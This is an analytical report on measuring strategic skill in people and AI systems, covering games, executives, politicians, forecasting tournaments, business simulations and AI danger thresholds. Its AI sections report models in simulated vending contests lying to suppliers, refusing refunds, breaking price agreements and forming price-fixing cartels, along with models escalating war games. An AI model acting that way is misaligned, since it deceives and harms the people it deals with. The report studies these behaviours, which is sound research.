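None of these tasks involves an opponent. Economists use a game to study how people reason about opponents. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Collins, in *Level-k thinking*, explains the usual way to describe players' reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average guess of such players is 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, which is about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. The guess at level *k* is

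50 × (2/3)^*k*

Anyone who continued this reasoning for ever would pick 0. Experiments usually find a mixture of levels 1, 2 and 3.

Depth of reasoning would be useful in a test of strategic skill if it were a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this by having the same people play two families of games. They found no correlation between people's depth of reasoning in one family and in the other. Separate tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict how deeply people reasoned in the games either.

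This is direct evidence against a general factor in strategic reasoning, but another finding by Georganas and colleagues weakens it. People's levels were fairly consistent from game to game within one family but not within the other. A score that is barely consistent across similar games can't correlate strongly with anything else. The result may therefore mean that one family of games measured depth of reasoning badly, rather than that depth in one setting is unrelated to depth in another.

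A skilled player also has good reason to change levels. If everyone else is a level-1 player, the best guess is 22, and someone who reasons to level 5 and picks 7 will do worse than someone who stops at level 2. Winning depends on judging how many levels the others will reason. Zhao (2020), in *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, gave players extra mental work and varied what they believed about their opponents. Their levels changed systematically from game to game, mostly as predicted by a theory in which people choose how hard to think. A player's level is therefore partly a decision about a particular game, so an employer would learn little from a candidate's level in one game. Profits against many different opponents would be a better measure.

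### What each test was checked against

| Test | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish tests at 18 | Appointment as chief executive | Median large-company head in the top 5% on combined traits |
| Swedish tests at 18 | Pay of large-company heads | About a tenth of the pay premium explained |
| Swedish tests at 18 | Company policies and performance | Very little explained |
| Intelligence, many samples | Mostly ratings, some objective results | Correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 corrected |
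| Officers' practical knowledge | Ratings by colleagues | Modest correlations |
| Assignment Game | Laboratory teams | Correlation of 0.23 |
| Assignment Game | Store sales | 0.19 standard deviations per standard deviation |
| Raven's matrices | Laboratory teams | Correlation of 0.22 |
| Raven's matrices | Store sales | No clear relationship |
| Leading laboratory teams | Promotions | 0.16 more a year per standard deviation |
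| Leading AI agents | Leading people on similar puzzles | Correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 corrected |
| Depth of reasoning in one family of games | Depth in another family | No correlation |

The highest correlation is between two versions of the same puzzle, much as the Forecasting Proficiency Test uses forecasts to predict other forecasts. The correlations with sales and company performance, which matter more to employers, are weaker. Noise explains some of the difference, because a store's sales depend on much more than its manager.

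Ratings and pay are easier to collect than results, but they can be misleading. A confident, articulate person may do well in an interview, impress her colleagues and negotiate a high salary without making better decisions, so a test of confidence could appear to predict success by all three standards. In the manager experiment, the self-promoters listed more management skills on LinkedIn than the lottery managers did (4.1 on average, compared with 2.4), but they were no better at managing.

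A test could be checked against the results of top leaders, but only with a large sample. Suppose a test correlates at 0.3 with chief executives' true effect on profits. If executives account for 13% of the variance in a year's profits, in line with the usual estimates, a six-year record has a reliability of about 0.47, and the observed correlation falls to about 0.21. Range restriction as strong as in the studies of intelligence and leadership would lower it to about 0.16. Researchers would then need about 300 chief executives with six years of results each to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Checking a test against the results of heads of government would be harder, because leaders account for a smaller share of the variance in a year's growth and few countries would let a researcher test their candidates.

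## Whether success in one field carries over to another

The ideal test of whether strategic skill transfers would be to score several hundred people in business, negotiation and military command, and calculate how strongly the scores correlate. Each person would need a long record in all three fields, and researchers would have to correct the correlations for range restriction and for the limited reliability of each score.

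If both records have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 shows up as 0.15, and researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If both reliabilities are 0.2, it shows up as 0.06, and they would need about 2,200 people. Correcting for low reliability doesn't make up for a small sample, because the correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 people and reliabilities of 0.2, the corrected correlation would have a typical error of about 0.5, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

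A short search found no study that tests whether strategic success in one field carries over to another, though one may exist. Very few people could take part in one, because few have led in two fields. Dwight Eisenhower commanded the Allied armies in western Europe and later governed the United States, but a handful of such careers is too few to yield a meaningful correlation.

Psychologists can easily test whether people who do well on one short mental test also do well on others. *Measuring Cognitive Abilities in the Wild* (2020) found one main factor behind people's scores, which accounted for 46% of the variance on standard tasks and 72% on a set of games. The researchers had expected a higher figure for the games because the games had 45 indicators, compared with 82 for the standard tasks, and so had less variance to explain. To study whether strategic skill carries over, researchers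 have to rely on people who happen to have worked in two fields.

### Fund managers who play poker

Some hedge fund managers also enter poker tournaments. Lu, Mortal and Ray (2019) found in *Hedge Fund Hold'em* that managers who do well at poker have significantly better fund performance. Culverhouse College of Business' *The Link Between Investing and Poker* reports that they outperform managers who play unsuccessfully by 1 to 5%, presumably in percentage points of return. This is close to the ideal design because it scores the same people in two fields where they compete against capable opponents.

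The link was stronger for tournaments with more entrants and for managers who had won several, as you would expect if poker results reflect skill. Suppose a tournament is a series of one-on-one rounds, and a good player wins 55% of them. With eight entrants, she has to win three rounds, and she is 1.3 times as likely as an average player to win the tournament. With 1,024 entrants, she has to win ten rounds and is 2.6 times as likely, so winning the larger tournament is much better evidence of skill.

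The link was also stronger for tournaments with higher entry fees, but this evidence is more ambiguous because a manager whose fund is doing well can afford to keep entering expensive tournaments until she wins one. Investors also put more money into a fund after its manager won a tournament, especially when the media had covered her poker. New money can push up the prices of what the fund already owns, which would improve its results without any skill.

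Even if skill explains the whole link, the study supports transfer only between similar fields. Both activities reward people who judge odds well, vary the size of their bets and give up on a losing position, but neither requires setting a direction for an organisation and keeping to it for years. Ordinary intelligence could also account for some of the transfer.

### Business people in government

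Many people move from business into politics, and voters seem to expect their skill to carry over. In a Gallup poll cited in *Business as usual* (Beach and Jones, 2016), 81% of Americans thought the country would be better governed if more people with business or management experience held office.

Kirkland (2017), in *America's Mayors*, tested whether business executives govern differently from other mayors, using data on the careers of mayoral candidates in 248 US cities between 1950 and 2007. About 32% of the mayors had owned or run a business. Cities that elect business people may differ from other cities in many ways, so Kirkland focused on close elections between a business executive and someone from another background. Cities where the executive barely won should be much like cities where the executive barely lost, so later differences between them should come from the election result.

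Two years after the election, cities that had narrowly chosen the executive spent $27 less per head on housing and community development, for which the average across all the cities was $52. They spent $90 more on roads. Kirkland found no clear change in total spending or taxes, but the estimate for total spending is imprecise, compatible with anything from about $210 less per head to $410 more, when the average was about $1,500.

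Kirkland tested ten categories of spending. If the mayors' backgrounds made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 9% chance of two or more significant results. The shifts are probably real, because they went in the direction Kirkland predicted, but they mainly reflect the mayors' values. Moving money from housing to roads doesn't necessarily mean a city is better governed. The mayor's party doesn't fully explain the shifts either. The published article, *Business owners and executives as politicians* (2021), concludes that a business background is not simply a proxy for being a Republican.

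Beach and Jones studied close elections to California city councils to test whether councillors with business experience achieved better results or set different priorities. Electing one had no detectable effect on unemployment, on whether the city avoided a deficit, or on total spending and its distribution. Voters were no more likely to reward these councillors at the next election, so they probably hadn't noticed any unmeasured benefits.

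These councils are a useful place to look for strategic skill because they set policy and leave a city manager to carry it out, so skill at running an organisation would hardly affect the results. But a typical council has five members, and the others could easily outvote one good strategist. Beach and Jones also identified business people from the occupations on the ballot paper, which puts the owner of a small shop in the same category as the head of a large company.

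Governors have more power, and the results for business people look better in that office. *Do Businessmen Make Good Governors?* (Neumeier, 2018) found that annual income growth was 0.5 percentage points higher under governors with a business background, and unemployment was 0.6 points lower. The private capital stock also grew faster, by 0.4 points a year. Income inequality did not change.

Timing could produce much of this advantage. The Public Affairs Council's *Do Business Leaders Make Good Governors?* reports that states tend to elect business governors when growth is low and unemployment and public debt are high. A state in a slump will often recover whoever is in charge. Neumeier therefore used a method called entropy balancing, which gives more weight to other governors who took office in similar conditions. If business governors inherited average unemployment of 7% and the others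 inherited 6%, the method would give more weight to the others from high-unemployment states until the group's weighted average was also 7%.

The method can balance only the conditions that the researcher has measured. An executive with a good job may wait to run until she sees signs of a recovery that last year's statistics don't show. Berry and Fowler found no significant effect of governors on income, but their test would probably miss an effect of this size. If a fifth of governors came from business and each added 0.5 points to growth, the difference would account for only 1% of the variance in growth (0.04 out of 4), assuming a standard deviation of 2 points.

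Even a real half-point gain might not be due to skill. If business governors raise growth by cutting taxes or regulation, another governor with the same opinions could do as well.

Close elections don't fully separate skill from selection either, because they make the cities comparable but not the candidates. If voters value business experience, an executive who only ties with her opponent must be less attractive to them in some other way, perhaps because she knows less about politics. That weakness could cancel out the benefit of her business skill and make transfer look weaker than it is, in Kirkland's study as well as in California.

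A more basic limitation of all these studies is that they compare business people with everyone else, when the claim about transfer is that *better* business people make better politicians. Someone who ran a failing company counts the same as someone who built a great one. If good strategists were equally common in business and law, business people as a group might govern no better than lawyers even if skill transferred perfectly.

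Comparing chief executives who served in the army with those who did not would raise the same problem. A former lieutenant carried out other people's plans. If he later avoids debt as a chief executive, the reason might be military discipline or the cautious temperament that led him to enlist. A draft lottery would rule out the second possibility, because chance would decide who served. But the comparison would still measure the effect of serving, regardless of how well someone served. The study of Union captains comes closer to testing whether success carries over, since it scored each captain's performance and found that the better ones later worked in better-paid occupations, though most of those occupations had little to do with strategy.

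### What chess masters learn

Research on expertise offers a reason to expect little transfer. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to agree on when to trust experts. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure. They report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they mostly agreed.

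Chess grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider the best ones. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight, and needs about 10,000 hours of practice to reach that level. That is one new pattern for every 6 to 12 minutes of practice over a decade.

Fire commanders seem to think in a similar way. They usually came up with only one plan, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They imagined how the plan would work in the fire in front of them, adjusted it if they saw a flaw, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix it.

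If chess skill depends mainly on learned patterns, most of what a chess master knows applies only to chess. An arrangement of pawns that exposes the king has no counterpart in a price war or a siege, so the master would have to learn the patterns of business or war from the beginning. Poker and investing may overlap more because both require estimating odds.

Some of the traits that make a person good at chess, such as intelligence or persistence, could also help in other fields. This makes correlations between chess and other activities hard to interpret. If strong players do well at mathematics, the game may have taught them to reason, or clever children may enjoy both. To tell these explanations apart, a school could randomly assign children to lessons in chess or in something equally engaging, then compare their progress in mathematics. A comparison with children who got no extra lessons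 would be less convincing, because extra attention alone might improve their mathematics.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually shows warning signs before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly.

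A regular environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good moves reliably improve the chance of success without guaranteeing it. They put long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual shares near the opposite extreme, where there is almost nothing to learn. The table applies the two conditions to the kinds of people whose records researchers have studied.

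| Role | Regular environment? | Practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, months ahead | Partly | Clear answers to a hundred or more questions |
| Forecaster, decades ahead | Hardly | Too late to learn from |
| Sports coach | Yes, with fixed rules | A result after every game |
| Chief executive, major decisions | Partly | Slow, with many other causes |
| General | Yes, though very uncertain | Quick, but from few battles |

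Coaches meet both conditions best, and they also show the clearest leader effects. Generals meet the first but usually not the second. Exercises and war games can give them more practice, but officers learn the right lessons from an umpire's verdicts only if the umpire correctly judges what would work in the next war.

Chief executives are the most disputed case. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein accepts that entering a market, buying a company and investing in research are not highly regular situations, but he thinks they have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman is more wary because such decisions are often nearly unique, and an executive may have a strong feeling about a product without considering what competitors are doing. He also thinks companies tend to promote lucky risk-takers, whose success then convinces everyone,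 themselves included, that they have good judgement.

Feedback can be misleading as well as slow. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the patients himself. A chief executive who gives her favourite project the best staff may likewise cause the success she predicted.

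Kahneman and Klein are probably too pessimistic about forecasting. They call long-term political forecasting impossible, mainly because of Tetlock's first study, but specialists later proved fairly accurate at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years. The poker study also casts doubt on their view of finance, because success at poker couldn't predict investment returns if those returns were pure luck. Either some fund managers have found cues that others miss, or poker players' funds do better for another reason.

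The two conditions apply to intuition rather than to slow analysis. An executive with no reliable hunches about mergers can still study how earlier mergers turned out and ask colleagues to find flaws in the plan. So a job that fails both conditions may still reward strategic skill, but long experience in it is weak evidence of that skill, and confidence is even weaker evidence.

### Expertise that comes in pieces

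Kahneman and Klein think that even within a profession, people are usually expert at some tasks and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company's products will sell, but not whether its shares are cheap. If skill doesn't extend across the tasks of one job, we should hardly expect it to extend between jobs as different as commanding an army and running a bank.

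Some of these examples may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the limits of the person. Hail might be hard for everybody to forecast, and the forecasters best at temperature might also be best at hail. Only a comparison between forecasters would show whether the two skills are correlated.

Klein mentions Lou Gerstner, who seemed to succeed in an unfamiliar field when he took over IBM. Gerstner did not understand the computer industry and did not pretend to, but people saw him as intelligent and open-minded, and he quickly won their trust. If his case is typical, executives carry over the ability to learn a new business rather than knowledge of an old one. But one famous success proves little, since other newcomers may have asked equally good questions and failed.

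### Three explanations

The evidence for broad transfer is thin, and it fits more than one account of strategic skill.

A general strategic ability may exist but be hard to detect in short track records. Good forecasters tend to be accurate about every region of the world, and fund managers who are good at poker seem to run better funds. But both examples involve judging probabilities, so the shared ability may just be skill at that. Depth of reasoning didn't carry over between families of laboratory games, though one of the measures was unreliable.

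Strategic skills may instead be separate, with intelligence contributing a little to each, in which case success in one field would correlate very weakly with success in another. Intelligence correlates at about 0.27 with leadership, after correction for range restriction. If it correlated equally with success in two fields that had nothing else in common, the correlation between the fields would be only 0.07 (0.27 × 0.27). If the measures of success had reliabilities of 0.5, researchers would need about 5,900 people to detect this correlation. However, most of the leadership studies used ratings rather than results, so intelligence could matter more than these figures suggest. If it correlated at 0.5 with success in each field, success in the two fields would correlate at 0.25.

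Success may instead depend mostly on knowledge of a particular field. That fits the research on chess, the nuclear specialists' advantage and the failure of some General Electric executives at companies that didn't suit their experience. The idea fits less well with forecasters' consistency across regions. Specialists also had no advantage in predicting border changes, though these may be too unpredictable for knowledge to help.

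A mixture of field-specific knowledge and shared intelligence probably best explains why researchers have found some transfer of skill between similar activities but little between distant ones. A moderate general ability remains possible, because nobody has measured performance in distant fields well enough to rule it out.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test people's intelligence as well as score them in several fields. If *r* is the true correlation between two fields, and *a* and *b* are the correlations of intelligence with each, the correlation among equally intelligent people is

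(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose that intelligence correlates at 0.3 with success in each of two fields. Intelligence would then fully explain a correlation of 0.09 between success in one field and success in the other, and adjusting for it would reduce that correlation to zero. A correlation of 0.4 would fall only to 0.34, so the fields must share something besides intelligence.

| Explanation | Correlation between distant fields | Among equally intelligent people | Top performers who change fields |
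|---|---|---|---|
| General strategic ability | Clearly positive | Still clearly positive | Beat equally intelligent newcomers |
| Separate skills, shared intelligence | Weakly positive | About zero | Match equally intelligent newcomers |
| Field-specific knowledge | About zero | About zero | Match other newcomers |

A positive adjusted correlation would not quite prove that a strategic ability exists, because ambition or hard work could also help people in every field. Researchers would have to measure those too.

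A laboratory version would be practical. Researchers could recruit people without selecting them for success and have each one play simulations of a war, a business and a negotiation against changing opponents. Unfamiliar rules would keep players from relying on existing knowledge. If lasting differences between players accounted for 10% of the variance in single-round scores, 36 rounds of each simulation would give scores with a reliability of 0.8. If the scores correlated strongly across simulations among people of equal intelligence and equal effort, the case for a general ability would be much stronger than it is now. If they didn't, noisy records would no longer be a good explanation for the lack of evidence.

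## How AI systems perform on strategic tasks

Very few people have a track record in several strategic fields, but a researcher can test one AI model on forecasting an election, choosing an investment and running a simulated company. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. Their results in business are much less consistent, and few business tests compare them with people.

### Forecasting tournaments

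The forecasting website Metaculus holds a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), humans came first and second in spring 2026, and an AI built by the start-up Preseen came third. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won the Cup before.

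A win is weak evidence of a lasting advantage when there are many entrants and only about fifty questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen. Part of an AI's advantage may also be that it never skips a question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd both against all 1,130 humans in the spring Cup and against the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was among those 54.

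A better comparison puts a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
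| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point deficit on a yes-or-no question means, for example, giving the right answer a probability of about 57% when the professionals gave it 70%. The bots closed nearly all of that gap within a year. The professionals' remaining lead of 0.26 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be up to about 6 points in either direction.

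Only the best bots tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot.

Forecasting accuracy depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Effort also helped people in the Good Judgment tournaments, where those who updated their forecasts most often were the most accurate.

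ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, gives a similar result. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, concludes that the best systems had probably caught up by July 2026. But *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that forecasters can see a market price for some events and copy it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Two forecasters who both copy the market price will tie, even if neither has any forecasting skill.

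An AI can also win by exploiting a bias in its opponent's forecasts. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a system from the start-up Samaya beat analysts' estimates of companies' quarterly earnings in 40 of 50 cases. Large US companies typically report earnings above the estimates about three-quarters of the time, so someone who added a cent to every estimate might win about 37. The chance of winning at least 40 would be about 1 in 84,000 if each case were a coin toss, but this bias makes a coin toss the wrong baseline.

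Like the tournaments for people, these tests have no opponent and don't require sticking to a plan. Alexander lists conditional forecasting as a remaining challenge for AI, for example estimating how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### Picking successful ventures

Choosing among investments is closer to strategy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 19 AI models to rank 30 technology projects by how much money each would raise on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for proposed products. All the projects were based in the United States and sought at least $10,000. They had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money, so no model could have memorised the results. The researchers published the predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

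The models and the human judges worked from the same project summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The 346 managers, recruited online, split the same comparisons and did three each. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without technology.

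| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column shows the money raised by a forecaster's five favourite projects as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers did well on this measure despite their poor overall ranking. Two projects, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, raised nearly four-fifths of the top five's total, so a forecaster's score depends mostly on picking those two.

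The paper's introduction and the university's press release, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), report that the best investor judged roughly 60% of pairs correctly. The figure in the detailed results is 67%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better and narrows the gap between the best model and the best human.

The best of 19 models also had more chances to be lucky than the best of three investors. The difference between the best model and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063. The evidence that Gemini beat the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). But the managers earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and their instructions described accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which may have confused some of them.

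The models also did well in a second sample of 26 projects, which no humans ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 and GPT-5-high, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, scored 0.69. Simply ranking the 14 physical products above the 12 apps, software products and websites would have come close, giving a correlation of about 0.58 with the money raised. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but the models may well have learned from their training text that physical products raise more than apps, which many managers might not know. Knowing how often a type of project succeeds is useful, but it is very different from spotting an opportunity that everyone else has missed.

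When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They acknowledge that the result may not extend to competition, where rivals respond to a company's choices. The forecasters had no influence on the projects and no plan to carry out, and the projects closed within weeks.

### Strategy simulations, Diplomacy and war games

According to Csaszar and colleagues, Allen and McDonald (2026) found that language models outperformed human decision-makers in simplified strategy simulations with well-defined payoffs. Simulations give more direct evidence of strategic skill than forecasting scores do, because they test decisions as well as predictions. But a simulation's designers decide beforehand which choices are rewarded, whereas chief executives often have to work out what matters and may not learn for years whether they were right.

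The board game Diplomacy adds opponents who can change their plans. Seven players negotiate alliances in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a good player has to win rivals' trust and anticipate betrayal. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games against people online. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

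Cicero had to maintain alliances over many turns, and its opponents could adapt to it. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a board everyone can see. Cicero also combined a language model with a planning program built for Diplomacy, so its success doesn't show that it could negotiate a merger.

War games have mostly tested how models behave rather than how well they play. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run fictional countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict. The countries could respond to one another over several turns, but the study had no human players to compare the models with. A tendency to escalate may be a sign of bad judgement, but it doesn't show who would win.

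### Running a business

Vending-Bench 2, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, tests whether a model can keep a business going for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. It also has to handle late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The test covers planning and negotiation, but much of the work is management in Kotter's sense.

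In a competitive version, the opponents can also adapt. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor, then undercut it. Claude Opus 5 made the most money, ending with an average of $11,182.

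Differences in honesty make these scores harder to interpret as skill. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was better aligned than several earlier Claude models but earned much less than Opus 4.7. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. A real company that did this might lose customers or be sued, so a simulation without those penalties would reward dishonesty too much. However, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, so cheating was not always the better strategy.

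AI agents have struggled more with real businesses. Futurism describes an experiment in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Newer models may do better. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, reports that an agent called Mona, which Andon Labs tested in a physical shop, made 44,000 Swedish kronor (very roughly $4,500) in sales and lost money on one event to gain publicity. The sales figure doesn't show whether the shop made a profit, and a single shop can't show how much of the result came from Mona's decisions rather than from location or luck.

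The table shows what each kind of test demands.

| Task | Main part of strategic skill | How long a plan had to hold | Could opponents adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournaments | Judging what is likely | No plan needed | No |
| Kickstarter ventures | Choosing among options | No plan needed | No |
| Diplomacy | Negotiating and anticipating rivals | One game | Yes |
| War games | Responding to other countries | Several turns | Yes |
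| Vending-Bench 2 | Planning and negotiating with suppliers | A simulated year | Only suppliers |
| Competitive version | The same, plus competing on price | A simulated year | Yes |
| Real kiosks and shops | Running a small business | As long as the business lasts | Yes, customers and suppliers |

AI has done best against people on tasks that require no planning or have fixed rules. This may be because these tasks are easier for AI, but they are also easier to set up as a fair comparison with humans.

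### Is there a general factor across models?

Two factor analyses of AI models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, neither of which tested strategy, reached different results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The scores correlated positively, as they do in human intelligence tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

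Some of this correlation may reflect only how much computing power and data went into each model. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading and running scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Similarly, large recent models beat small old ones at almost everything. To find out whether two abilities are related for other reasons, a researcher would have to compare models of similar size and age, like comparing children born in the same year.

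The venture study is a small test of whether strategic foresight is related to general ability. Its figures imply that the models' accuracy correlated at 0.57 with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions in many fields. The correlation was only 0.20 with MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, and 0.30 with a programming test.

Smelser describes Humanity's Last Exam as a measure of graduate-level knowledge across many subjects. Csaszar and colleagues emphasise reasoning instead, partly because MMLU-Pro had no significant link with venture forecasting. The exam requires both, so the correlation can't show which of them matters. With only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the exam's correlation of 0.57 runs from about 0.16 to 0.81, and the interval for MMLU-Pro from −0.28 to 0.60. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the models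 as independent, whereas most versions of GPT-5 produced rankings that correlated with one another at 0.80 or more.

The true correlation with Humanity's Last Exam could also be higher than 0.57. The models' performance in the first sample of ventures correlated at only about 0.54 with their performance in the second. If we treat 0.54 as the reliability of a venture score, correcting for it raises the correlation with the exam to about 0.77.

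General ability is less useful for predicting which of the strongest models will do best. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 led an index of general capability by two points. But according to Distill Intelligence, the model underperformed on Vending-Bench, even though it formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. Claude models also ranked near the bottom in the venture study, despite excellent scores on most common benchmarks.

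These cases don't rule out a general factor. Range restriction weakens correlations among top models, just as it does among chief executives, and five runs of a business simulation may be too few to rank models that perform similarly. A better study would give dozens of models from different developers the same forecasting, investment, negotiation and business tasks, then test whether the scores still correlate after adjusting for release date and general ability. No such analysis of strategic tasks seems to exist yet, so the evidence for a general strategic factor is little better in AI than in humans.

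### What thousands of runs can and can't show

Researchers can have a model run the same simulated business as often as their budget allows, each time from the same starting position and with no memory of earlier attempts. Suppose that differences between models account for 5% of the variance in the result of a single run. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five runs then has a reliability of 0.21, compared with 0.84 for 100 runs and 0.98 for 1,000. Repetition gives these studies a large advantage over studies of human leaders, who can't govern the same country again from the same starting point.

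But repetition removes only the luck that changes from run to run. Running a model again on the same 30 Kickstarter projects would not remove the luck of which projects happened to be live that week, and the models' order changed considerably when Csaszar and colleagues switched to new projects. They also tried combining ten runs for each of four models. Accuracy rose slightly for three models and fell for the fourth, and the average change was about zero. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so ten runs contain much less information than ten independent forecasters. Csaszar and colleagues give this formula:

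effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of runs and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.9, ten runs give about as much information as 1.1 independent runs, and a million runs give about the same.

The same problem applies to the simulation itself. Suppose its designers assume that customers never remember being cheated. A model that cheats them will do well in all 1,000 runs, and its average will measure very precisely how well it does when customers forget. Varying the prices, suppliers and rivals would help, but the same designers would still choose what to vary. Vending-Bench 2 added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands after Andon Labs learned from real deployments that its first version was unrealistically orderly.

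Suppose that skill in a simulation correlates at 0.3 with skill in running real businesses. With a reliability of 0.21, the simulation's scores would correlate at about 0.14 with real skill. More runs would make the scores more reliable, but could not raise that correlation above 0.3. To find out whether the correlation between the two skills is 0.3 or 0.8, researchers would have to put many different models in charge of real businesses and compare their profits with their simulation scores. Those profits would depend on luck as much as any chief executive's do, and researchers could not rerun the year to average out the luck.

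## Defining a danger threshold by strategic skill

A danger threshold is a level of AI capability at which developers or governments should apply stronger precautions or limits. Some writers on AI risk would set one at the point where AI becomes better than people at strategy. Nobody has a good measure of how skilled the best human strategists are, so it is hard to test whether an AI has reached this threshold.

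### Three definitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop. One is "strategizing", which Barak and Edelman summarise as the ability to make long-term plans to achieve distant goals. The others are improving AI systems, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom thinks an AI that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five.

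Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also counts strategy as one of several skills that can give an AI system "advanced capability". Carlsmith defines this as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power to whoever does them well. His examples are business, military and political strategy, scientific research, engineering, hacking and persuasion. An AI could therefore meet the definition by excelling at engineering, even if it were poor at strategy.

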